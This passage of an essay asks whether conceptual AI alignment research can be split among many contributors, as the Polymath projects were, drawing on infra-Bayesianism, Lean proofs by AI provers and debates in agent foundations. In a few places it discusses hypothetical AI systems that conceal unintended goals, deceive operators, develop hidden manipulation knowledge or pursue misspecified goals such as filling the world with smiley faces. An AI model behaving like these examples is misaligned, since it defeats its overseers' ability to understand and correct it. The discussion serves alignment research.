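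A volunteer also has to accept the plan's premises to believe that solving its subproblems would advance alignment. Turan and colleagues assume that training AI on human feedback will not be enough, and that nobody will be able to completely reverse-engineer an arbitrary advanced AI. A researcher who disagrees could solve the bargaining problem without believing that this had brought alignment closer.

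Someone else has proposed dividing alignment into two parts. One group would build a system that optimises any given mathematical function better than people can, while another would express human values as such a function. Computer scientists could probably work on the optimiser, but the other group would be left with nearly all the philosophy. The proposer acknowledged that deciding how to divide the problem had to rest on intuition.

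The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has put more effort into presenting problems in terms that outsiders already use. Its Alignment Project restates parts of alignment for complexity theorists, economists, learning theorists and others. AISI's *Learning Theory* is aimed at people who study mathematically what algorithms can learn from data. For each topic, it explains the problem and why it matters, then separates established subproblems, with references, from questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work. This is close to the list of open problems that Muehlhauser had wanted for Friendly AI. The questions vary a great deal in how much they leave for the outsider to define:

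| AISI's question | What an outsider would have to supply |
|---|---|
| Is there a computable way of favouring simple hypotheses that lets an agent plan optimally in polynomial time? | A construction and a proof; the target is nearly precise |
| How fast do models forget safety constraints during further training, and is there an upper limit? | A measure of forgetting, then a bound |
| When two AI systems debate, do more rules of consistency rule out false arguments faster than true ones? | A formal version of the hypothesis, then an experiment |
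| Is there a statistic that reveals whether a model is concealing a goal its training did not intend? | Most of the concept, including what it means for a model to have a hidden goal |

For the last two questions, AISI is handing over conceptual work as well as technical work. That may be sensible, because a learning theorist could know a suitable definition that alignment researchers have never seen. But somebody then has to judge whether the definition captures the original worry, as mathematicians had to with Gowers's question about "explicitly defined" spaces.

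### AI provers as a test of problem structure

An AI system that proves theorems is an extreme case of an outsider. It doesn't need to care about alignment or trust the person who posed the problem, but someone has to state the problem precisely. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of computation.

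It is unclear whether any of the 4,000 problems came from alignment theory, but the release suggests a rough test that alignment theorists could apply to their own questions. If a prover settles a question, that question had a clear target and checkable steps. If they can't state the question in a form the prover can work on, part of the conceptual problem remains. They learn much less from a failed attempt, because OpenAI reported progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it had tried, and a precise problem may still be hard.

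The conjecture about stochastic and deterministic latents passes this test. In October 2025 a language model helped Wentworth and Lorell prove a partial replacement for their faulty lemma. In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen guessed that an automated prover might solve the conjecture within a year or two. That summer Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of getting models to write the proof in Lean, and he had a complete one in August, seven months after the guess. The proof shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Another researcher had tried to do the same with Anthropic's Fable, but gave up after the model repeatedly found and repaired flaws in its own argument.

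Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it proves what its author intended. In this case there was an independent check, because someone else had written the conjecture in Lean without AI before Lorell's announcement, and then derived that version from his proof.

The discussion that followed was like a miniature Polymath8, with AI models doing most of the calculation. Contributors lowered the constant from 1,771 to 698 and later to 96, and one showed that it can't be less than 1.948. One contributor extended the theorem from two observations to any number. Another wanted a stronger version, in which Γ leaves no more correlation between X and Y than Λ does, and a reader posted a refutation by Claude. Suppose X and Y are two correlated bits. A stochastic latent can reveal X one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, which removes a little of the correlation and introduces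 a very small error. A deterministic latent that removes any of the correlation introduces at least as much error as revealing X every time, which is a hundred times more. Revealing X less often in the stochastic case makes this ratio as large as one likes.

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, objected to the way AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI made a related point about its October release, calling it "The beginning, not the completion".

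Lorell's proof largely supports the medallists. He did not try to write it out in prose, and when a reader asked why such a simple statement had been so hard to prove, he had no idea. The original constant was too large to be useful. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees only that some deterministic one has an error of at most 1.771 bits, which is more than the one bit of information a yes-or-no variable can contain. If the true constant is about 2, as the numerical evidence suggests, a proof that gives several hundred probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the statement is true. One contributor who had used a lot of computing power on the problem did not think it was particularly important for the wider research on natural latents.

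The objection is weaker when an AI system finds a counterexample. Claude's pair of bits shows in a few lines why the stronger conjecture fails, and the person who proposed that conjecture started on a weaker version. The objection is also weaker when a researcher mainly needs to know whether a simpler definition will do, since a correct answer is useful even if nobody understands the proof. But real AI systems will match any definition of an agent or a concept only roughly. To judge whether a theorem still applies to them, researchers have to know which of its assumptions matter, and they can't learn that from a proof nobody has been able to follow.

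## Whether alignment theorists share a working language

In *Reinventing Discovery*, Nielsen argued that collective work scales up only where people have a *shared praxis*, a common body of knowledge and techniques that lets them agree on whether they have made progress. One of his examples is a domino puzzle. In the classic version, the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. They can't, because every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the two missing corners are the same colour. Once one member of a group sees this, the rest will agree, even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

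A shared praxis takes more than a shared vocabulary or a shared goal. Economists use the same terms and many of the same methods but disagree on some of their most fundamental questions, so Nielsen considered economics a borderline case. Physicists looking for a quantum theory of gravity have the same goal, but they don't yet know how to do experiments that would decide between their approaches. Nielsen thought their starting assumptions had become partly a matter of taste, and that large groups could collaborate only within each camp.

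A field can also have a shared praxis for only some of its questions. *A networker's manifesto for open research* (Gilding, 2012), a review of Nielsen's book, gives HIV/AIDS and climate change as examples, since work on both involves contentious matters of ethics, politics and power as well as science. Alignment theorists likewise agree on what counts as a proof, but much less on which theorems are worth proving.

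### Tao as a translator

Gowers's notation was enough for most of the discussion in Polymath1, but Randall McCutcheon posted useful comments in the language of ergodic theory, which Gowers understood "only in a very limited way". Where a combinatorialist asks whether a set of whole numbers contains three evenly spaced members, an ergodic theorist may ask whether a moving point can be in the same region at three evenly spaced times. *Polymath* (2009), a mathematician's blog post, quotes Gowers as explaining that Tao was "a master at translating concepts back and forth" between the two fields, so Gowers benefited from McCutcheon's comments indirectly.

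This worked because people in both fields settle questions by proof, so the participants shared a method even when they lacked a common vocabulary. Anyone who doubted one of Tao's translations could check whether the translated argument was valid.

Mathematicians get little credit for this kind of work. The blogger spent between two weeks and a month understanding the proof of a central theorem in their own subject, aperiodic tilings, but this did little for their CV because it did not lead to a paper. The blogger urged Polymath to make clear explanations one of its goals, since many more people can find a better way to present an idea of Tao's or Gowers's than can come up with one.

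### What infra-Bayesianism generalises

Infra-Bayesianism is a good test of whether alignment theorists can read one another's work, because it is among the most mathematical theories in the field. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. The standard guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true. An AI system in the real world can't rely on this assumption, because the world contains the system itself and much more. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that an agent cannot even treat every environment as possible.

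A learner that is wrong about one part of the world can also go wrong about another part that it could have understood. Suppose it watches a stream of bits. The even-numbered bits are 1s 60 per cent of the time, and the odd-numbered ones are 1s a third of the time. The learner has only two hypotheses:

| | Even bits are 1s | Odd bits are 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 60% of the time | 50% of the time |
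| Hypothesis B | 50% of the time | 40% of the time |
| Truth | 60% of the time | 33% of the time |

Hypothesis A is exactly right about the even bits, but B is closer on the odd ones, and B's advantage there outweighs A's on the even bits. Each pair of bits typically multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 1.03. After a few thousand bits, the learner is almost certain of B and so believes, wrongly, that the even bits are like tosses of a fair coin.

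An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the odd bits unspecified. It is a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which the even bits are 1s 60 per cent of the time, whatever the odd bits are. The agent judges each policy by how well it would do under the least favourable distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect to do at least as well as that worst case. Economists and decision theorists already used such sets, under the name of imprecise probability. Kosoy and Appel combined them with the theory of *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards.

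The difficult part is learning from an observation. In one of Kosoy and Appel's examples, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. It doesn't know which of two sets of rules applies. Under Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent should clearly say "tails" when the coin lands tails. Before the toss, its expected rewards depend on what it plans to say if the coin lands heads:

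| Plan for heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore plans to say "tails". If the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. Kosoy and Appel solve this by having the agent remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 on average under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse Heads. Adding this back restores the figures in the table. The sets in their theory therefore contain more complicated objects than probability distributions, and much of the mathematics is about these objects.

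### Whether other researchers can read it

Kosoy and Appel warned readers that the posts required loading "a tower of novel concepts" into one's head and that nobody could read them in a single sitting. They organised a group read-through on a chat server, partly to find collaborators. In his podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Daniel Filan said that many people seemed to be putting off reading the posts because they looked "a bit mathy" and the benefit was unclear.

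Others have since explained the theory repeatedly. The links under the original introduction include a guide from 2021, another from 2022, a "very non-technical explanation" from 2023, and two introductions from 2025 to parts of the background. In March 2023 someone offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend their introduction, which uses obsolete notation, and refer newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Gelb devotes the second part to ordinary reinforcement learning theory, including *regret*, which measures how much worse an agent does than if it had known its environment from the start, before she generalises these ideas. The full theory also uses measure theory and functional analysis, which mathematicians usually study at university but many programmers never learn.

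A short explanation from the right person can still help a lot. One reader who had given up after four of the posts guessed in a comment that the theory was about probabilities over Bayesian agents. A researcher in the field replied that it was mostly about sets of probability distributions, with a good rule for updating them, but could not remember why one couldn't just update each distribution separately. Kosoy then gave the reason, which is the problem in the coin example. Tao helped Gowers in much the same way, although Kosoy's explanation came years after the original posts.

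Specialists in other fields had already worked on some of the same mathematics. Kosoy told Filan that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule, but expressed it in terms of orderings of policies. She also knew of a paper on learning in zero-sum games that could be translated into a result about infra-Bayesian agents. Another researcher, Cole Wyeth, titled a 2025 post on the *Infra-Bayesianism* list "I 'invented' semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory".

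### Whether researchers agree that an argument has succeeded

Anyone who learns the definitions can check the theorems of infra-Bayesianism. Researchers are more likely to disagree about the assumptions that make it important for alignment. The first is that experiments alone cannot show that advanced AI is safe. The second is that a mathematical theory can supply the missing guarantees, and the third is that the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning. Many researchers accept the first assumption but doubt the second, and a correct proof within the theory gives them little reason to change their minds.

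Kosoy's own method also relies on judgment as well as proof. She translates an informal problem into mathematics, using the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something difficult to prove, then tries to remove those assumptions one by one. If the mathematics leads to conclusions that make no sense for the original problem, she revises the model. Other people can check her proofs, but they may disagree about which conclusions make no sense.

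Some examples are clear enough to settle such disagreements. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI system's camera and every pixel goes black. The system could conclude that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this, because the laws of physics don't depend on any particular camera. But if the system describes the world entirely in terms of its own observations, "all pixels black" is a very simple condition, so the system may take it seriously. Everyone can agree that a good theory should prevent this mistake.

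In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose an agent that describes the universe from the outside and then searches that description for places where its own program is running. They presented it as a formal theory of naturalised induction, one of the informal problems on MIRI's 2014 agenda. But Kosoy told Filan that their article contained no proof of any bounds on how much such an agent could lose. She suggested quantum mechanics as a further test, because a good theory of how observers fit into the world should also clear up the confusion about what quantum mechanics describes. She had sketched a proof that her approach reproduces the usual predictions, but had written out the details only for simple special cases. Physicists could check a complete proof but might still not accept that the approach explains quantum mechanics, because several rival interpretations give the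 same predictions.

### How long newcomers need

Kosoy and Appel wrote in 2020 that there was "a lot of shovel-ready work available" for people with the right mathematical skills. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), Kosoy described many directions that researchers could pursue in parallel. She planned to accept two to four people for three months. They needed experience proving non-trivial original theorems and had to pass a mathematics test. She expected most to be doctoral students or postdocs.

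Even with this background, a typical participant would spend the three months writing a more detailed or rigorous explanation of an existing idea, possibly with proofs of some basic results. ELK, by comparison, had taken Karnofsky less than a working week. People may well be able to work on Kosoy's directions in parallel, but only after they have learned a long series of concepts that build on one another.

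Her earlier students achieved mixed results. In *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, some of them developed an idea she had outlined and tried several ways to repair its known problems, but reported that "we fail to find something that works". This was still useful to anyone who might have tried the same repairs. In *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, Kosoy linked to three pieces of work by her winter 2022 students and said that the most impressive one was still unpublished. One student from that group had taken a long-term position working on the agenda. She also released recordings of her lectures to a later group as *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*.

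The 2025 programme drew modest interest and did not go ahead for lack of funding. Kosoy asked what had put people off, but got few replies. One reader wanted to see the list of projects before spending time on an application, and another was waiting to decide until after a course on learning theory. The modest interest is weak evidence that the mathematics was the obstacle, since few people with mathematical training want to leave their own subject for alignment anyway.

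### Attempts to build common ground

MIRI opened a forum for agent foundations in 2015 to give researchers a place to talk. Anyone could read it, but only approved people could post. This kept the discussion at a high level, but it would have shut out someone like Jason Dyer. MIRI also supported workshops, called MIRIx, that volunteers organised in their own cities. Kosoy and Appel's read-through took place on a server called MIRIxDiscord.

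Discussion has since moved mainly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In 2026, one reader with little experience of the field had the impression that research happened in small cliques that used the forums mostly to publish results. If so, newcomers see the finished arguments but miss the conversations in which people worked out what their terms meant, whereas Polymath participants had those conversations in public.

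Also in 2026, another researcher tried to map the whole field in a table of research agendas against open problems. Four of the problems had very little work listed, including how an agent can trust a successor that it cannot fully verify. The researcher could not tell whether people were neglecting these problems or working on them under other names, or whether the table was wrong. A Polymath8 participant could look up the best result for any part of the problem, whereas in alignment it is hard even to find out who is working on the same problem.

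The researcher also tried to turn each problem into a proposition that is either true or false, and used an AI model to write parts of the argument in Lean. A reader who examined the code objected that one supposed theorem about debates between AI systems was a trivial inequality between integers, whose variables had names that suggested debate. The researcher agreed that the theorem's name was misleading and later revised the map in response to this and other comments. The two evidently shared standards for judging Lean code. But the code did not give them a common language for alignment, because someone still had to decide whether a variable's name matched what the mathematics described.

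### The comparison with continental philosophy

In 2026, a similar worry led a newcomer to superintelligence alignment to compare agent foundations with continental philosophy. The newcomer's main example was the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who used symbols and equations to write about language and desire. Readers can enjoy working out what Lacan's formulas mean, and feel clever for using his terms, without learning anything that would help them predict what people will do. The newcomer felt similarly when reading some alignment theory, where arguments often seemed to move from one metaphor to another with no clear link to reality.

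The newcomer's example from alignment was Andrew Critch's series of posts about boundaries. Critch began with familiar cases, such as an employee who keeps work separate from personal life. He later defined a boundary using a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Someone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by learning about the outside. The newcomer liked the informal idea but doubted that the mathematics captured it, and worried that the mathematics added precision to something inherently approximate.

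One reader replied that researchers cannot experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist, so they have to rely on theory for now. Another listed ARC's work on ELK, Kosoy's research and logical induction as counterexamples, and pointed out that analytic philosophers also tend to start from thought experiments rather than axioms. A third noticed that the newcomer was accusing the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism, and thought each complaint called for a different comparison. The newcomer accepted that the examples could be better and said the post was not a critique of agent foundations as such.

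The comparison with Lacan fits the theorems poorly. Nielsen thought science could advance because scientists can be "wrong in a clear-cut way", and Wentworth and Lorell were wrong in that way about a lemma on natural latents, which two readers refuted. Nobody could refute one of Lacan's equations like this. The comparison fits the step before the theorems better, when a researcher replaces an everyday word such as "boundary" with a definition. Researchers have no agreed method for judging whether the definition is a good replacement, although examples like the towel over the camera can rule out some bad ones.

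Another commenter sympathised with the newcomer for a more practical reason. After surveying agent foundations for a talk, this commenter had concluded that its research programmes were proceeding fairly independently and that the field had no good way to build on the progress any of them made. In the talk, the commenter suggested some questions that would connect the theories to existing AI models, such as whether Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian reasoner. Researchers from different camps could work together on questions like this if they first agreed on what such a reasoner would look like inside a neural network.

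### Several languages as several bets

Nobody knows which mathematical description of agents is right, so there is a good case for pursuing several. If everyone adopted Kosoy's framework and one of its assumptions turned out to be wrong, the whole field would have made the same mistake. Researchers who develop their own concepts may also notice things they would miss if they used a common vocabulary.

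Independent work is especially valuable when it converges, as it did on Turing's definition of computation. While Gilboa and Schmeidler started from decision theory and Kosoy and Appel were looking for guarantees about learning agents, the two pairs arrived at equivalent rules for updating. Kosoy and Appel could have saved some effort by finding the earlier paper first, but the agreement is modest evidence for the rule. Noticing and proving such agreement takes people who know at least two of the field's languages.

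Few people in alignment theory study more than one agenda closely, and those who do get little credit for it. Kosoy considers other agendas useful mostly insofar as researchers can combine them with hers. David Matolcsi published "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism" in 2023 and later wrote about the obstacles in ARC's agenda, so at least one person has studied both agendas closely enough to criticise them.

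Kosoy gave Filan an example of how such a connection might help. Abram Demski had asked what it means for an AI model to tell people the truth, as ELK requires, if the model describes the world in terms of its own observations and people describe it in terms of theirs. Kosoy suggested that both descriptions could refer to facts about which programs are running and what they output, which her theory makes precise. An ELK researcher would have to learn a lot of infra-Bayesianism to judge whether this helps, and would still have to explain how the owners of the vault could learn from a fact about programs whether their diamond is there.

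## Whether progress depends on one researcher's evolving framing

Some people in the field think it is no accident that so few researchers work on more than one agenda. In their view, each agenda grows out of one person's way of seeing the problem. That person keeps revising it, so others can't easily take over part of the work. If they are right, a Polymath for conceptual alignment problems would struggle even with a good host and a shared language. Their argument has three premises:

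1. In conceptual work, the question changes as the researcher comes to understand it better.
2. The researcher's reasons for changing it are largely tacit, meaning that the researcher acts on them without being able to state them fully.
3. A subproblem that other people take on is therefore likely to be out of date before they finish it, or their solution will miss the point.

If all this is true, conceptual work mainly needs one researcher's time, and extra people add little.

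### Why time may matter more than numbers

Yudkowsky defended the conclusion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper about how quickly an AI system could improve itself. He argued that some discoveries have to happen one after another, as the jet plane had to come after the internal combustion engine. Intel had not doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast, presumably because it expected its most valuable discoveries to build on ones it had yet to make. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies", though he admitted that he was judging most fields from a great distance.

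One of Yudkowsky's examples resembles Polymath. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky's explanation was that members who had analysed a position could share their understanding only by putting it into words. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, and wrote that this weakened the evidence substantially. The game also had fixed rules and a fixed goal, so it can only show that ideas are hard to explain, not that questions change.

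Yudkowsky thought it more plausible that science scales badly because of human institutions than because of the problems themselves. One of his guesses was that an organisation has room for one to five "heroes", and that other capable people stop trying when they see these places are taken. He worried that he had discouraged others in this way by becoming "that Friendly AI guy". If institutions are the cause, better ones could help, and Polymath was an attempt to build one. His observation therefore supports the conclusion of the framing argument but not its premises.

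An alignment researcher has since made a similar complaint about the field, that its researchers don't "stack". If they did, four times as many would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, each newcomer able to lead starts off in a new direction. Assistants might double one leader's speed, but the researcher had tried and failed to get several people to lead work in the same direction. Readers suggested other causes, including a forum culture that rewards people for inventing their own concepts, whereas academic journals expect authors to build on earlier work.

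### Concepts that have to change together

*A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, gives a reason to expect the question to keep changing. One of its examples is the statement that a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction from the people who run it, doesn't optimise to deceive its operators. To test a definition of corrigibility against this statement, a researcher has to know what "optimise" means. If it means steering the world into a small set of possible states, "the world" has to include the agent's own thoughts, because the operators may inspect them and the agent could deceive them by thinking in a misleading way. A researcher who started with a question about corrigibility therefore ends up asking what the world contains.

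Benson-Tilsen suspects that some improvements require changing several concepts at once, and that changing only one would make things worse. He compares this to a climbing move in which the climber lets go of the wall and has to land on several holds at once. Such work would be hard to divide in the usual way, because if a host gave "optimise" to one group and "deceive" to another, each group would be trying to settle its concept while the other was changing the concepts it relied on.

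Benson-Tilsen also imagines a researcher who wants to make an AI system honest, hoping it would then reveal everything that guides its plans. The researcher turns to a more manageable task, training a reporter to read facts from another system, much as in ELK. But the reporter may cover only some of what guides the system. If developers delete whatever the reporter labels as knowledge about manipulating people, they may push the system to develop equivalent knowledge that the reporter doesn't recognise. A crowd could build excellent reporters without achieving the full disclosure that made honesty attractive. Benson-Tilsen adds that the people who posed ELK seem perfectly aware that such concepts are problematic.

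Not everyone expects so much upheaval. *We are confused about agency* takes its title from a common saying in agent foundations and argues that the saying is probably wrong. According to the essay, economics, statistics, decision theory and other fields very likely contain most of the necessary concepts already. Agency may be like biological life, which has some unifying principles and many different mechanisms. If so, researchers would do best to choose a specific confusion to work on, as most agendas already do. One example is what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

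One critic replied that physicists before Einstein could have defended their ideas of space and time the same way, by pointing to the accurate equations that used them. The essayist answered that making AI safe is an engineering problem, more like landing on the moon than inventing relativity. Another critic observed that a biologist just after Linnaeus, a century before Darwin, might have felt that classifying species had cleared up the confusion about life. These analogies can't settle how much the concepts of agent foundations will change. But if the essayist is right, a well-chosen subproblem has a good chance of still mattering when somebody solves it.

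### Definitions that change through argument

The Polymath1 participants changed how they tried to prove their theorem but kept its statement fixed. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (published as a book in 1976) is about the harder case, in which mathematicians change the statement they are trying to prove. It is written as a classroom discussion of Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

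The teacher presents a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. A pupil then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula gives 4. Some pupils want to redefine "polyhedron" to exclude it, while others want to give up the formula. A more productive response is to find the step of the proof that fails. The hollow cube can't be stretched flat after one face is removed, so the class can restrict the theorem to polyhedra that can. Later counterexamples lead to further conditions, and mathematicians eventually asked which features of a shape determine the number. A picture frame made of flat faces gives 0, for example, because it has a hole through the middle.

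Here public argument changed the question, and the reasons for each change were explicit. Lakatos gave a second example in which mathematicians found a new concept this way. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that when infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite total at every point, the total is also continuous. There were counterexamples, and in 1847 Philipp Ludwig von Seidel found the proof's hidden assumption, which was that the sums approach their total at a similar rate everywhere. This condition is now called uniform convergence. Seidel could find it by examining the proof, without needing to share Cauchy's intuitions.

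Lakatos's classroom is fictional, though, and his footnotes show that the real arguments took place over more than a century, mostly between people who worked alone and published their results. Simon Lhuilier noticed the hollow cube about twenty years before Johann Hessel described it in 1832. The history is good evidence that one person can take up and improve another's framing, but weak evidence that a group can do so in a few weeks.

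A live discussion provides a little evidence. Pease and colleagues report that Lakatos's account fits excerpts from the third of the small Polymath projects on olympiad problems, where examples made up the largest share of the mathematical discussion. But the researchers chose those excerpts by hand, and the participants were trying to solve a fixed puzzle, so their counterexamples could change a lemma or somebody's understanding of the puzzle, but not what they had to prove.

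The mathematicians in Lakatos's story also had a formula and a proof to criticise. Alignment theorists with only an informal notion can still offer counterexamples, but they have no proof to show them which assumption to change.

### How much of a framing people can write down

In a conversation transcript published by MIRI (2014), Holden Karnofsky began by saying that he didn't really know what its researchers were doing or why. Yudkowsky said that his next task was to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible", perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. Much of his framing was evidently still unwritten, but Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's problems later that year, so other people had understood it well enough to explain it.

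The conversation also shows how someone can draw out an unstated reason. Yudkowsky asked the others to imagine an AI system that makes people happy only because its goal is to make them smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it fills the world with smiley faces. Jacob Steinhardt objected that such a system would be extraordinarily dysfunctional. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought it would have a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the system would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that its programmers had misunderstood its goal.

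After more objections, Yudkowsky stated the principle behind the example. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, so it can correct itself, but nothing similar happens when it has the wrong values. Steinhardt restated this as the claim that information about the world can't by itself tell a system what to value, and said he thought they agreed. They still disagreed about whether a system that understood people well would naturally form a concept of human flourishing. Even so, two people with very different views had turned Yudkowsky's intuition into a claim that others could examine.

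Other parts of a framing are harder to pass on. When Steinhardt complained that the imagined systems were too simple, Yudkowsky said of any better one Steinhardt might specify, "I will break that one, too." Others can check each flaw he finds, but this may not teach them to find the next one. Benson-Tilsen thinks that examples of a missing concept "don't translate well to other minds", because a researcher usually comes across them only after a long inquiry. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also suggests that if the real skill of science passes down through a few lineages of experts who can't fully explain it, countries may know how to train people to publish papers but not how to produce scientists.

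People can learn such skills by working closely with someone who has them. Appel joined Kosoy in developing infra-Bayesianism, and the researcher who complained that his colleagues don't stack named the pair as an exception. This supports a weaker version of the premise, that a researcher can share a framing with a few close colleagues but not with a crowd of strangers.

Results spread much faster. In a comment on another essay, Muehlhauser recalled that Gowers and the mathematician John Baez were discussing MIRI's first mathematical result on Google+ within hours of its publication. They could understand the mathematics without accepting MIRI's view of AI, but that doesn't show they would have chosen to work on MIRI's next problem.

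### Problems that outlast the framing behind them

A subproblem can survive even if the theory that inspired it is wrong. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, the substance then believed to fill all space. His colleague Peter Guthrie Tait began to list the possible knots, which might have explained the different chemical elements. Thomas Kirkman, an English clergyman, and Charles Little, an American professor, joined the work, and by 1900 the three had tabulated the knots with up to ten crossings. Mathematicians kept using the tables after physicists gave up the ether. In 1974 Kenneth Perko, a New York lawyer, showed that two of the entries were the same knot.

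Strangers could use, correct and add to the tables because the question made sense without Thomson's theory. But the tables never explained atoms, so the work was useful for a different purpose from the one that motivated it. The example is also favourable, since people tend to forget subproblems that nobody needed again.

Alignment theory has similar cases. Machine learning researchers reused the proof that two FairBots cooperate, but the proof no longer answered MIRI's question once MIRI had moved to agents that use logical induction. Anyone can still use the theorems about logical inductors, although MIRI has stopped most of its work on agent foundations. A precise definition seems to keep a result meaningful, but the result can still become irrelevant when researchers change their questions.

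A new framing might keep more of the old results than this suggests. In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, a commenter argued that a theory of agents with limited computing power should agree with the existing theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. Relativity similarly agrees with Newton's mechanics at low speeds, so engineers still use Newton's equations. If a future theory of agency behaves like this, it will contain many current theorems as special cases. The essayist replied that a clean theory would behave this way if one exists, but that this is no reason to believe one does.

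Outsiders may also solve a subproblem in a way that misses the point. Ball describes a mild example, in which astronomers offered prizes for algorithms that could map dark matter from the way its gravity distorts images of galaxies. The winning entries did about 30 per cent better than the standard algorithms. But David Harvey, one of the astronomers, said that none was ready to use on real data, and that it was very hard to develop an algorithm from somebody outside the field. The computer scientist who came second later collaborated with Harvey. Continued contact can therefore repair a mismatch, but it takes more of the insider's time.

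### Lone geniuses and simultaneous discoveries

Chris Hallquist's *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky, agrees that research benefits more from extra time than from extra people, but doubts that the difference is as extreme as Yudkowsky believed. Hallquist thinks it more likely that scientific problems were getting harder, so fields needed more people to keep the same pace. He also argues that people give lone geniuses too much credit. For example, some people apparently think Einstein invented the atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project involved more than 100,000 people and relied on a lot of basic science done after 1905.

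His other evidence was that scientists increasingly share Nobel prizes and that single-author papers have almost disappeared from science. This trend may be partly because researchers add names to improve their publication records. Hallquist answered that philosophers have the same incentive but have not done so, because collaboration obviously benefits them less.

That answer weakens his case as it applies to conceptual alignment. He was asking whether a small organisation could build advanced AI before Google or the US Department of Defense, and a large engineering project clearly benefits from more staff. Deciding what "corrigible" should mean is more like philosophy, the field where he expected collaboration to help least. One of his readers suggested that extra people should help most with a problem that needs several separate insights, while individuals should do best when somebody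 has to keep a large, complicated problem in mind.

Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, accepted most of Hallquist's criticism and doubted that MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself. He added that detailed histories of a breakthrough show how much it built on earlier advances, mistakes and half-formed ideas, and he pointed to the long list of discoveries that several people made independently. If different people often arrive at the same idea, it can't depend entirely on one person's private intuitions. But independent discovery usually happens when a field already shares a problem and a set of methods, and agent foundations mostly lacks these.

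He didn't claim to know how well MIRI's own subject could be divided among researchers. He listed this as a strategic question he expected to answer mainly by doing the research. He also thought that very good philosophical skill was extremely rare and that large organisations weren't looking for it, so a small group might recruit a surprising share of the people with it. On that view, a few people matter a great deal but can work together.

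### Theories that groups have built

In 2014 Gil Kalai told Ball that he would like "a Polymath devoted to theory-building rather than to specific problem solving". He also wanted projects that ran for longer and less intensively, so that people could join or leave when they liked. That format would suit a conceptual problem better than the six-week rush of Polymath1, but it would be hard to keep people interested without a single problem to solve. Gowers had started the Tricki, a collaborative collection of mathematical techniques, but according to Pease and colleagues, it lost out to the question-and-answer site MathOverflow because the Tricki's contributors weren't motivated enough.

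Mathematicians had built a theory together the year before. *Homotopy Type Theory* (2013) came out of a special year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The book combines type theory, a language for mathematics in which a computer can check proofs, with homotopy theory, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. Dozens of people contributed, and the main group wrote about 600 pages in less than six months, working in the kind of shared online files that programmers use.

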